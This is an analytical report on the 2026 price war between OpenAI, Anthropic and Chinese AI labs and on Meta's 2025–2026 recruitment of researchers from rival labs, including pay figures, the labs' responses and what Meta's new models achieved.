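Token prices also don't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored about 84% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, for $33.27, while Luna matched it for $1.33 at its launch price. Luna was 25 times cheaper for the task, although its token prices were only five times lower. The other factor of five presumably came from using fewer tokens, or more cached ones. This is OpenAI's own comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that the cost of some work fell much faster than token prices.

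### Signs that the two labs copied each other's prices

Until August, OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all three sizes of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's ratio was five to one. The August promotion cut Sol's output price by more than its input price, bringing the model to Anthropic's ratio, and OpenAI kept that ratio for its standard GPT-6 prices. OpenAI had been charging a tenth of the input price for cache reads. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with cache reads at a twentieth, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

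Several OpenAI and Anthropic prices became identical. GPT-6 Astra cost the same as Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol cost the same as Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 had the same input and output prices as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. In October Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 the same prices as GPT-6 Luna for prompts up to 100,000 tokens. These were a tenth of the prices that *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* lists, which are $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged more than OpenAI for longer prompts, so it matched only the price that customers were most likely to compare.

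Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, since companies like round numbers, but four of them, along with two changes to OpenAI's price ratios, are hard to explain unless the labs were studying each other's price lists. They are much better evidence than a shared launch date, because a price contains two or three numbers and a company can easily change it within days.

Bloomberg reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was considering lower token prices if Anthropic cut its own. But OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra before Anthropic had lowered the price of any existing model. The Sol promotion fits the report better, since it came 11 days after Anthropic made Sonnet 5's low price permanent.

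Two labs that charge identical prices may both be avoiding a deeper price war, since a lab trying to take customers from a rival would normally charge slightly less. But the matching prices were far below those of June, so the labs had at least not prevented prices from falling. GPT-6 Sol also cost half as much as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on the same day, although Woolf considered GPT-6 Sol a poor model.

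### Chinese competition

Anthropic's prices do little to explain the 80% cut to Luna. Haiku 4.5 cost about as much as Luna did at launch, so OpenAI could have undercut it with a much smaller reduction. The chart that OpenAI published with the new price suggests it was responding to DeepSeek. The chart compares models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

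DeepSeek charged 43.5 cents for input and 87 cents for output on V4 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. At launch, Luna had cost more than twice as much for input and nearly seven times as much for output. After the cut, Luna's input was cheaper than V4 Pro's, but its output still cost more. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash was cheaper still. The example coding task would have cost about 8 cents at V4 Flash's April prices, compared with $1.80 on Luna in June.

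The size of each cut also fits this explanation. Chinese models had their greatest advantage in cheap, high-volume work, which was Luna's market. That day, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Terra's new price was lower than that of Moonshot AI's larger Kimi K3, which cost $3 for input and $15 for output.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported on 14 August that rising AI bills were helping the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek win users from Silicon Valley to Europe. Open models processed more than half of all text on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Some of those models may have been American or European. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform. Customers seem to have moved a lot of simple work to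 cheap models while still paying for Claude when they needed something better.

The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* attributes Luna's new price to Chinese competition. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) mentions both Anthropic and Chinese models in connection with the Sol promotion. These are reporters' interpretations, but OpenAI itself put DeepSeek in its chart, which shows that it expected customers to compare Luna with DeepSeek. The chart was made for marketing, so it can't establish why executives approved the cut.

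Competition from Google may also have prompted OpenAI to cut Luna's price. Just over a week earlier, Google had released two cheaper models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* names Flash-Lite as a direct competitor alongside the Chinese models. OpenAI would therefore have had some reason to cut the price even without Chinese competition, but perhaps not by 80%.

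Chinese prices may also have affected Anthropic indirectly. If DeepSeek pushed down Luna's price, and Anthropic then priced Haiku 5.5 to match GPT-6 Luna, Chinese competition helped to set Haiku's price even if Anthropic was only looking at OpenAI. The same could be true of cache reads. In April DeepSeek already charged 2% of V4 Flash's input price for them, a bigger discount than either American lab offered that summer.

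Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", TechCentral.ie reported. The warning shows that Anthropic takes commoditization seriously, but it doesn't single out any competitor, and it would apply if either OpenAI or Moonshot caught up with Claude. TechCentral.ie added the comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

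### How much the labs saved on serving

OpenAI gave lower costs as its reason for the July cuts. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also reports that experiments Sol designed and ran made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), explain that moving data around memory can leave chips idle even when each calculation is fast, and that Sol found calculations the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

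If both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would have cut the cost of serving it by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 is roughly 0.7), far less than the 80% price cut. The new price would cover that reduced cost only if serving Luna in June had cost OpenAI less than about 29 cents per dollar charged. OpenAI must therefore have had a very large margin at launch, made further savings it did not quantify, or accepted a loss. The company also credited "years of improvements", but it had already made most of those when it set the June price.

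Lower costs explain Terra's 20% cut much better. They don't explain the timing of Sol's cut, because OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged on the day it announced the efficiency gains, then offered a temporary discount three weeks later. Savings from better software don't end after three months, so the temporary discount looks more like an attempt to win customers or to test their response before changing the permanent price.

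According to Woolf, Anthropic similarly said that Opus 5.5 was priced lower than Opus 5 because it needed less computing power. This is a plausible explanation for the 20% reduction in input and output prices, though Anthropic gave no figure for the saving.

Tom's Hardware doubted that running AI had become much cheaper. It argued that OpenAI's profit margins would shrink or disappear, and that the company might be betting on much greater use to make up for lower prices. This criticism is probably right about Luna, because its price cut went far beyond the savings OpenAI described, but it is less convincing for Terra.

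### Earlier price wars

US labs were already competing on price before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI halved the price of its main model when it replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o in May 2024, and by August it had halved the input price again, to $2.50 per million tokens. It also introduced GPT-4o mini at 15 cents per million tokens for input and 60 cents for output. Google then cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to 7.5 and 30 cents, half the price of GPT-4o mini. According to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's token prices fell by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024.

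Chinese labs had their own price war in 2024. DeepSeek cut V2's price to 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance also cut their prices. GPT-4o mini's input price was only a cent higher than DeepSeek's, so Chinese prices may have had some influence. However, *Prices Tumble* places the Chinese companies at the lower end of the market and Google and OpenAI at the higher end. Competition from open models can also be domestic, since cloud companies were selling Meta's openly available Llama 3 70B for an average of 78 cents for input and 95 cents for output.

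Some prices rose despite competition. In late 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the previous Haiku, "to reflect its increase in intelligence", as quoted in Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*. The new price was $1 for input and $5 for output, the same as Haiku 4.5's a year later. OpenAI also doubled its flagship price with GPT-5.5. Labs can raise prices like this when customers think the new model is clearly better.

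DeepSeek's R1 put more pressure on the American labs because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost about 27 times less, according to Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*, which argues that US labs had been earning healthy margins until then. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model by 80%, from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output. The Hans India's *OpenAI Launches o3 Pro, Slashes o3 Model Costs by 80%* compares the new price with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude prices, and mentions DeepSeek only as a competitor to an open model that OpenAI was still preparing.

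OpenAI cut o3's price almost five months after R1's release, so the cut was probably not a direct response. Woolf argues that no company cuts a price by 80% without some outside pressure, but OpenAI had cut o3's price by the same percentage a year before it cut Luna's, with no obvious Chinese trigger. The 2024 cuts and the o3 cut suggest that American labs would lower prices considerably even if they competed only with each other.

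### Customers' spending

OpenAI gained business from Anthropic during 2026. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many labs, analyzed what about 120,000 companies spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's share of that spending fell from three-quarters at the beginning of the year to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Ramp, a finance company, found a similar shift among its 70,000 customers, who in mid-September spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December. Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week.

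Neither sample represents the whole market. OpenRouter's data mostly covers AI startups, along with some older technology companies and large enterprises. Its customers can also switch models easily, so they probably react to prices more than most businesses do. Ramp's customers tend to be fast-growing and enthusiastic about technology, and its figures leave out individual developers. Vercel's data suggests a different split between the two labs than OpenRouter's. If Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of all spending on Vercel, it received at least that share of the spending on the two labs combined.

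OpenRouter's comparison also cannot show how much business either lab lost to Chinese models, because it counts only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending also understates growth in use when prices fall. If OpenAI halves its prices and its revenue stays the same, its customers are using twice as many tokens. OpenAI's deepest cuts were larger than Anthropic's, so its share of use probably grew by more than its share of spending.

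Price was one of several reasons for the shift. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, estimated that he spent about 20% less with OpenAI than he would have with Anthropic, and called GPT-5.6 "the main catalyst" for switching. Retool also avoided Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic planned to keep users' data for 30 days, which conflicted with Retool's promises to its own customers. David Zhu of Reevo, which makes sales software, wanted to save money and depend less on one supplier. Claude Code had also had frequent outages in the spring.

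thezvi adds that many people disliked Anthropic's Opus models from 4.7 to 5 and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which fits a loss of customers to OpenAI, but lower prices and weaker models would both have contributed. OpenRouter's figures for the start of the year and for September can't separate the effect of the July and August cuts from everything else that happened in between.

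### Whether cheap tokens speed up research

A price cut doesn't directly help a lab's own researchers, because they don't pay the API price. Outside researchers and startups can run more experiments for the same money, which may help them discover useful methods, but they don't train most frontier models. The efficiency gains behind some of the cuts matter more. If OpenAI can serve its customers with a fifth less computing power, it can use the freed computing power to train new models.

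But customers may use up that saving. According to Vercel data that Woolf reproduces, the average cost of a token fell to 43% of its April level by October, while total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. If each token took 30% less computing power to produce, serving them all would still require at least 60% more computing power than in April. The real increase was probably smaller, because many customers switched to cheaper models, which need less computing power per token. Still, a lab with limited chips may have to choose between serving new customers and training its next model.

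Lower prices also leave less money for research unless sales grow enough to compensate. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue. With the same use and costs, prices 11% lower on average would have eliminated that profit. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, thezvi notes, so it could have continued its research through a long price war.

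The danger is greater over several years. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on computing, which it must pay even if prices collapse. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has committed about $600 billion by 2030 and missed revenue targets earlier in 2026. A long price war could force either company to slow its research, or push it to release stronger models faster so it can charge more for them.

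In the short run, the cuts probably had much more effect on customers' choice of lab than on how quickly AI improved. The clearest contribution to faster development was the work OpenAI described, in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers make its own systems more efficient. Price competition makes such work more urgent, but a lab without rivals would also want to do more with its chips.

### What a single seller would charge

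A standard economic formula gives a company's most profitable price as its cost of production multiplied by e ÷ (e − 1), where e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The formula assumes that e is the same at every price and greater than 1. A lab with close competitors has a higher e than a single seller, because a small price cut attracts the competitors' customers, while a single seller can gain sales only from people using more AI.

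Suppose serving a million tokens costs 10 cents. A lab for which e is 5 would charge 12.5 cents, while a single seller for which e is 1.5 would charge 30 cents. If the cost fell to 8 cents, the lab would charge 10 cents and the single seller 24 cents, each 20% less than before. A merger could therefore make AI considerably more expensive without preventing prices from falling as costs fall.

The formula doesn't show how far prices would rise after a real merger, because nobody knows how much extra use lower prices create. According to TechCentral.ie, Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar said even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. But some of that growth would have happened at the old prices, as models improved and more companies adopted them.

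A single owner of all the US labs would still face Chinese competitors. It would probably have cut Luna's price sharply anyway, because keeping the launch price would soon have lost it simple, high-volume work to DeepSeek. It would have had less reason to discount GPT-5.6 Sol, price Haiku 5.5 to match GPT-6 Luna, or halve GPT-6.1 Sol's cache price a week after Opus 5.5 came out. A merger would therefore raise prices mainly for customers who need the best models, because the Chinese alternatives to those models are weaker.

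If the US labs had stayed separate but had faced no foreign competitors, Luna's price might have fallen by much less, while the prices of Sol and Opus would probably have fallen almost as far as they did. In either case, the example coding task would probably have cost more than $2.40 by the end of September, but less than the original $9.00 because the labs had also found cheaper ways to run their models.

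## Meta's 2025 pay offers to rival researchers

Competition between AI labs raises pay for the people who build AI, even as it lowers prices for customers. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and several startups, offering some of them packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. The reported sums are hard to compare because some cover a single year and others four or six. Many also came from people with a reason to overstate or understate them.

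### Why Meta was bidding

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and developers were unimpressed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had claimed that Llama matched or outperformed the industry's leading models. Researchers largely concluded that Meta had designed it to look more advanced than it was, according to Quartz.

That month Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts what the two men later said about the call on a podcast. Two days after it, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people, or "talent density", and being ready to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and willing to rebuild the team, but he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

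Meta also had trouble keeping its existing employees. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks hiring, put Meta's retention rate at 64%, compared with 80% at Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*).

In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Wang left to run Meta's AI work. The money funded Scale's business and let shareholders cash out, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026). It was not Wang's pay, though reports often mention it alongside the pay offers. Wang had never led the training of a frontier model, so Zuckerberg was betting on his ability to recruit and organize.

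On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which put all of Meta's AI teams under Wang and added a new group to build the next generation of models. (Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.) In a memo to staff, he promised to do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Meta's advertising business brought in more than $40 billion a quarter, so the company could keep bidding for a long time without earning anything from AI.

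### What Meta offered

The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, who said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", including signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay of more than that.

Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month with two colleagues, said he had not received a $100 million signing bonus, according to The Decoder (2025). His denial does not disprove Altman's claim, because Altman had not named him and was describing offers rather than signed contracts. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's statements "dishonest" in an internal meeting that leaked to The Verge. But he acknowledged that Meta had made some very large offers, which he said went to a small group of leaders and were more complicated than a cash bonus. Bosworth also told staff that $100 million was some new hires' total compensation,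 according to a Wired report cited in DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman looked good if his staff were turning down very large offers, and The Decoder suggests he may have wanted to disrupt Meta's hiring by pushing it to offer bigger salaries. Bosworth was speaking to Meta employees, most of whom had no prospect of earning $100 million.

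Sources with direct knowledge of the deals told Wired that Meta was offering up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year. Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees, and they included shares that vested immediately. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the reports were false. According to DeepLearning.AI, Meta had not offered $300 million to any of the ten researchers who had moved from OpenAI by then.

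If Wired is right, the argument over the term "signing bonus" matters less, because Meta's shares trade publicly and shares that vest on the first day are almost as good as cash. But Bloomberg reported that Meta's share grants typically depended on performance and might take more than the usual four years to vest, which makes them very different from a signing bonus. Meta probably gave different people different terms.

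Most candidates seem to have been quoted much smaller sums. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune (2025) that Zuckerberg was calling potential hires and offering at least $2 million a year. An AI researcher told the magazine that most of the $2 million would be in shares. Das later said that candidates from big labs were negotiating for more than $10 million a year.

Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, accepted a package from Meta worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg. Matt Deitke, a young researcher with his own startup, turned down $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to as much as $250 million over four years in shares and cash, according to a New York Times report cited in International Business Times UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Deitke accepted and joined in July.

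The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg tried to buy the company and then approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. He offered Tulloch a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Tulloch refused. According to The Independent, Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous" and denied that Meta had ever wanted to buy Thinking Machines.

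Tulloch joined Meta a few months later anyway. His pay is not public, as Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* notes, so $1.5 billion is not a confirmed salary.

| Recipient | Reported value | Period | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff, according to Altman | $100 million bonus, plus even higher yearly pay | Bonus on joining | Signing bonus and other pay | Altman said none of his best people had accepted; Bosworth disputed the description |
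| Leaders of the new lab, according to Wired | Up to $300 million, with over $100 million in the first year | Four years | Included shares that vest immediately | At least ten offers to OpenAI staff; Meta denied the figures |
| Ruoming Pang | Over $200 million | Several years | Split between cash and shares unclear | Accepted |
| Matt Deitke, first offer | $125 million | Unclear | Unclear | Refused |
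| Matt Deitke, second offer | Up to $250 million | Four years | Shares and cash | Accepted |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Heavily dependent on bonuses and share price | Refused; Meta denied the figure; he later joined on unknown terms |
| Other recruits, according to Das | From $2 million to over $10 million a year | Yearly | Mostly shares at the lower figure | Unclear |

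### What a package is worth in a year

Deitke's $250 million over four years comes to $62.5 million a year. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that senior research scientists at Meta earned up to $581,000, so Deitke's package was worth more than 100 times as much per year.

That is the most he could expect at the share price used in the estimate. Suppose $50 million of the package was cash and $200 million was shares. If Meta's share price fell by 30% before he received any shares, they would be worth $140 million and the whole package $190 million, or $47.5 million a year. If everything vested evenly and he left after one year, he would keep about a quarter of the package.

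Forfeited shares also make the raise smaller. A hypothetical researcher who is due $40 million in OpenAI shares over the next four years and accepts $100 million from Meta over the same period would receive $25 million a year. But $10 million of that would replace the shares she forfeits, so she would gain $15 million a year. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, reports that Meta's packages included compensation for forfeited shares. OpenAI's top researchers reportedly already earned more than $10 million a year, so for some of them an offer at the level Das described would not have been a raise.

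Researchers considered more than money. Some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. Tulloch's first refusal makes financial sense, though, because investors had just valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion. Even a 2.5% stake for a co-founder would have been worth $300 million on paper.

### How OpenAI and other labs responded

Altman's claim that none of his best people had accepted soon looked premature. Beyer's group left within days. Meta then signed four more OpenAI researchers on 27 June, according to *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT.

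Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that weekend that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said he and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers from Meta, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp". The company was about to close for a week so that employees could rest, and one of its leaders warned that Meta would use the break to press people into deciding quickly and alone. OpenAI told staff they did not have to accept "exploding offers", which expire within a short time. The memo shows that OpenAI was responding to Meta, and it is much stronger evidence of cause than any of the shared launch dates.

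By the start of 2026, OpenAI was giving employees more in shares than its competitors did, letting new employees' shares vest sooner, and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that DeepLearning.AI cites. Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive, but it also means employees forfeit fewer shares if they quit. A rival then has fewer shares to replace, so OpenAI may have made some of its staff cheaper to poach.

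The retention bonuses were far smaller than Meta's largest offers. OpenAI may have responded to those offers with individual counteroffers, which Chen and Bosworth both mentioned, but no terms are public.

OpenAI's pay had started to climb well before Meta's campaign gave it a strong push. The Information reported that OpenAI's share-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion. OpenAI had also offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and share packages above $20 million to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites.

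Apple declined to make Pang a counteroffer. Matching Meta would have meant paying him more than any Apple executive except Tim Cook. Google DeepMind was reportedly already using noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months while it paid their full salaries. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and said xAI's shares had greater growth potential. xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta.

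Of all these responses, DeepMind's use of noncompete clauses is the most likely to have slowed AI development. A researcher who spends a year on paid leave under a noncompete contributes nothing to either lab during that time, while one who accepts a counteroffer keeps working.

### Who moved

Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*. Meta failed to hire Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect.

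DeepLearning.AI counted at least 16 scientists and engineers who had joined Meta from other companies by the summer of 2025, ten of them from OpenAI. Jack Rae, who had worked on pretraining, and Pei Sun, who had worked on Gemini, came from Google. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also joined.

OpenAI had itself recruited Beyer and the two colleagues who left with him from Google DeepMind. The three opened OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, months before Meta hired them.

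In December 2025, Chen said on a podcast that Meta had $10 billion to spend on talent and had pursued half of his direct reports (Fortune, 2025). His claim about his staff is more reliable than the budget figure, because he knew which of them Meta had approached but had no obvious way to know Meta's budget. Meta was still hiring from OpenAI in August 2026, when Luke Metz joined (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

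Tulloch, one of Meta's hires, left in September 2026, after less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one person briefed on the matter, that he had waited for Meta to launch its Muse assistant first. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in late November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

### What Meta got

Meta's spending produced few visible results for most of a year. Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Wang gave executives a progress document with hardly any details at the end of 2025. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

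The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. In September Meta launched a personal assistant, also called Muse, which became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and was downloaded 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the lab's models that it called frontier-class. Meta's share price rose, and that week Wang announced that Apple would make Meta's open-weight models available on Macs.

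Downloads and share prices reflect marketing and investors' hopes as well as the quality of a model, and "frontier-class" is Meta's own description. But Meta, which many had written off, went from an embarrassing release to a competitive one in 18 months.

Meta's spending on data centers and other capital projects also grew, from $72.2 billion in 2025 to a planned $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, so the new researchers do not deserve all the credit. But computing power alone would probably not have been enough, because Meta was already one of the biggest spenders when it produced Llama 4, and Zuckerberg blamed the project's direction. The new hires knew what leading labs did differently. In a June memo published by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg credited individual recruits with work on OpenAI's o-series reasoning models and on GPT-4o's voice mode and image generation. A month later he made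 Zhao the new lab's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

### Why a bid can exceed what a researcher adds

A researcher who changes labs can help one lab and hurt the other, so each may be willing to pay her more than her work adds to their combined profit. Suppose she raises the yearly profit of whichever lab employs her by $60 million, with $20 million coming from new business and $40 million from customers who leave the other lab.

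If she works at either OpenAI or Meta, that lab gains $60 million a year and the other loses $40 million. Hiring her away from OpenAI would therefore leave Meta $100 million a year better off and OpenAI $100 million worse off. If they bid against each other, her pay could approach $100 million a year, although she adds only $20 million to their combined profit. A single owner of both labs would pay her no more than $20 million.

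The example leaves out what her work is worth to customers and to science, which could be far more than $20 million. It also treats her knowledge as something only one lab can have. In practice, she can tell Meta which approaches worked at OpenAI and which wasted months, and her former colleagues will still know this too. OpenAI loses only her future work and some of its lead. A move can therefore spread useful methods even when labs bid for her mostly to take customers.

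DeepLearning.AI explains the high pay more simply, arguing that salaries are small next to the cost of data centers. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is less than a tenth of 1% of Meta's capital spending in 2025, so a researcher who made that spending 0.1% more productive would earn back his pay. This explains why a researcher might be worth $62.5 million to Meta, but not why Meta had to pay that much. An employer with no competitors could pay far less for the same work, as Apple and Google tried to do by agreeing not to recruit from each other.

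Meta put the researchers it hired in a small group that built its most important models. A lab might also hire someone simply to keep them away from its rivals, which The Independent mentions as a consolation for overpaying, but nothing suggests that Meta hired people to leave them idle.

### Higher pay and faster research

Much of the money simply moved from shareholders to employees without affecting research. This happens when OpenAI pays a retention bonus to someone who would have stayed anyway, or when Meta offers a candidate more than it takes to persuade them to move.

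Hiring can change the speed of research by changing who works on what. Meta had plenty of computing power but a weak model, so experienced researchers may have been more useful there than at OpenAI, where they had many equally skilled colleagues. If so, the moves sped Meta up more than they slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called the loss of the four researchers "huge", but the company still released GPT-5 that August and several more models before the end of the year. No public evidence shows how much sooner those models would have arrived if everyone had stayed.

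Even a large gain for Meta would not have advanced the frontier at first, because Meta was catching up with models that customers could already buy elsewhere. Meta could still have sped up the leading labs by threatening to overtake them, but OpenAI's two code reds over rivals were about Google and Anthropic, and in September 2026 Ethan Mollick still saw a large gap between the leading models and the rest. Meta's hiring therefore probably made one lagging lab much faster and had only a small effect on the best models available before October 2026. That effect could grow if Muse Wonder's successors take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

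The bids may also have weakened oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) points out that they made it harder for the US government to hire technical experts. To test frontier models, an agency needs people who understand them, but ordinary public salaries cannot compete with even the $2 million minimum that Das described.

### Whether China was a reason

Zuckerberg's stated reasons were that he wanted Meta to lead and was unhappy with Llama 4. Neither the published passages of his June 2025 memo nor Witman's account of the October 2026 podcast mentions China or DeepSeek. Journalists mostly name American rivals. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as does Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed Wang in May 2026.

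Lutz names DeepSeek, along with OpenAI and Google, among the rivals Meta needed to catch. But she gives no source, and Fortune used generative AI to help draft the article, so it is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg was thinking.

Zuckerberg discussed DeepSeek and China for nearly five minutes in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel soon after Llama 4 came out. DeepSeek may also have helped create the problem Zuckerberg was trying to solve, by making Llama 4 look worse. Its R1 model had come out less than three months before Llama 4, and developers could download both, so R1 was an obvious comparison.

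Meta's choice of recruits is clearer evidence of domestic rivalry. It tried to hire people from OpenAI, Google, Apple, Anthropic and American startups, and those employers had to respond to its bids whether or not a Chinese lab existed. Even if every frontier lab had been American, Meta would still have been behind and needed the same researchers.

A single owner of the US labs could have moved Zhao to the Llama team without bidding for him, but it would still have had to pay researchers enough to stop them from leaving to start companies. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion when it had only about 50 employees, so founding a startup would remain attractive as long as investors were willing to fund one. A merger would end most of the bidding between established labs, but the best-known researchers could probably still command very high pay.

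## Researchers changing labs in 2026

Four well-known moves in 2026 suggest more mixed reasons for changing labs than Meta's 2025 campaign, which made pay look like the main one. Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May. In June Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In July Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup Meta had tried to buy, for OpenAI. Nobody has published what any of the four earns in the new job, so the evidence is mostly what they and their colleagues said.

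### What the four researchers said

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had left in 2024 to start Eureka Labs, an education company. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) calls his hiring the "latest barb" in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, but no rival lab lost an employee. Karpathy wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to get back to research. He would have needed to join a frontier lab for that even if there were only one. His new team uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, so of the four moves, his is the most directly connected to faster AI development.

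Weng worked at OpenAI from about 2018 to 2024, rising to vice president of research and safety. On 27 July she published a farewell letter to her colleagues at Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying that the constant stress and workload had become more than her body could bear. OpenAI soon confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on recursive self-improvement, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*.

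Weng also wrote that she did not want to be a co-founder in her next job, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). Her move to another high-pressure company may therefore contradict the letter less than it seems to, because a research leader has a narrower job than a co-founder, who is responsible for the whole company. OpenAI had probably been talking to her before she resigned, but her explanation could still be true. Her departure left Thinking Machines with two of its six co-founders, and 13 of its 42 founding members had gone.

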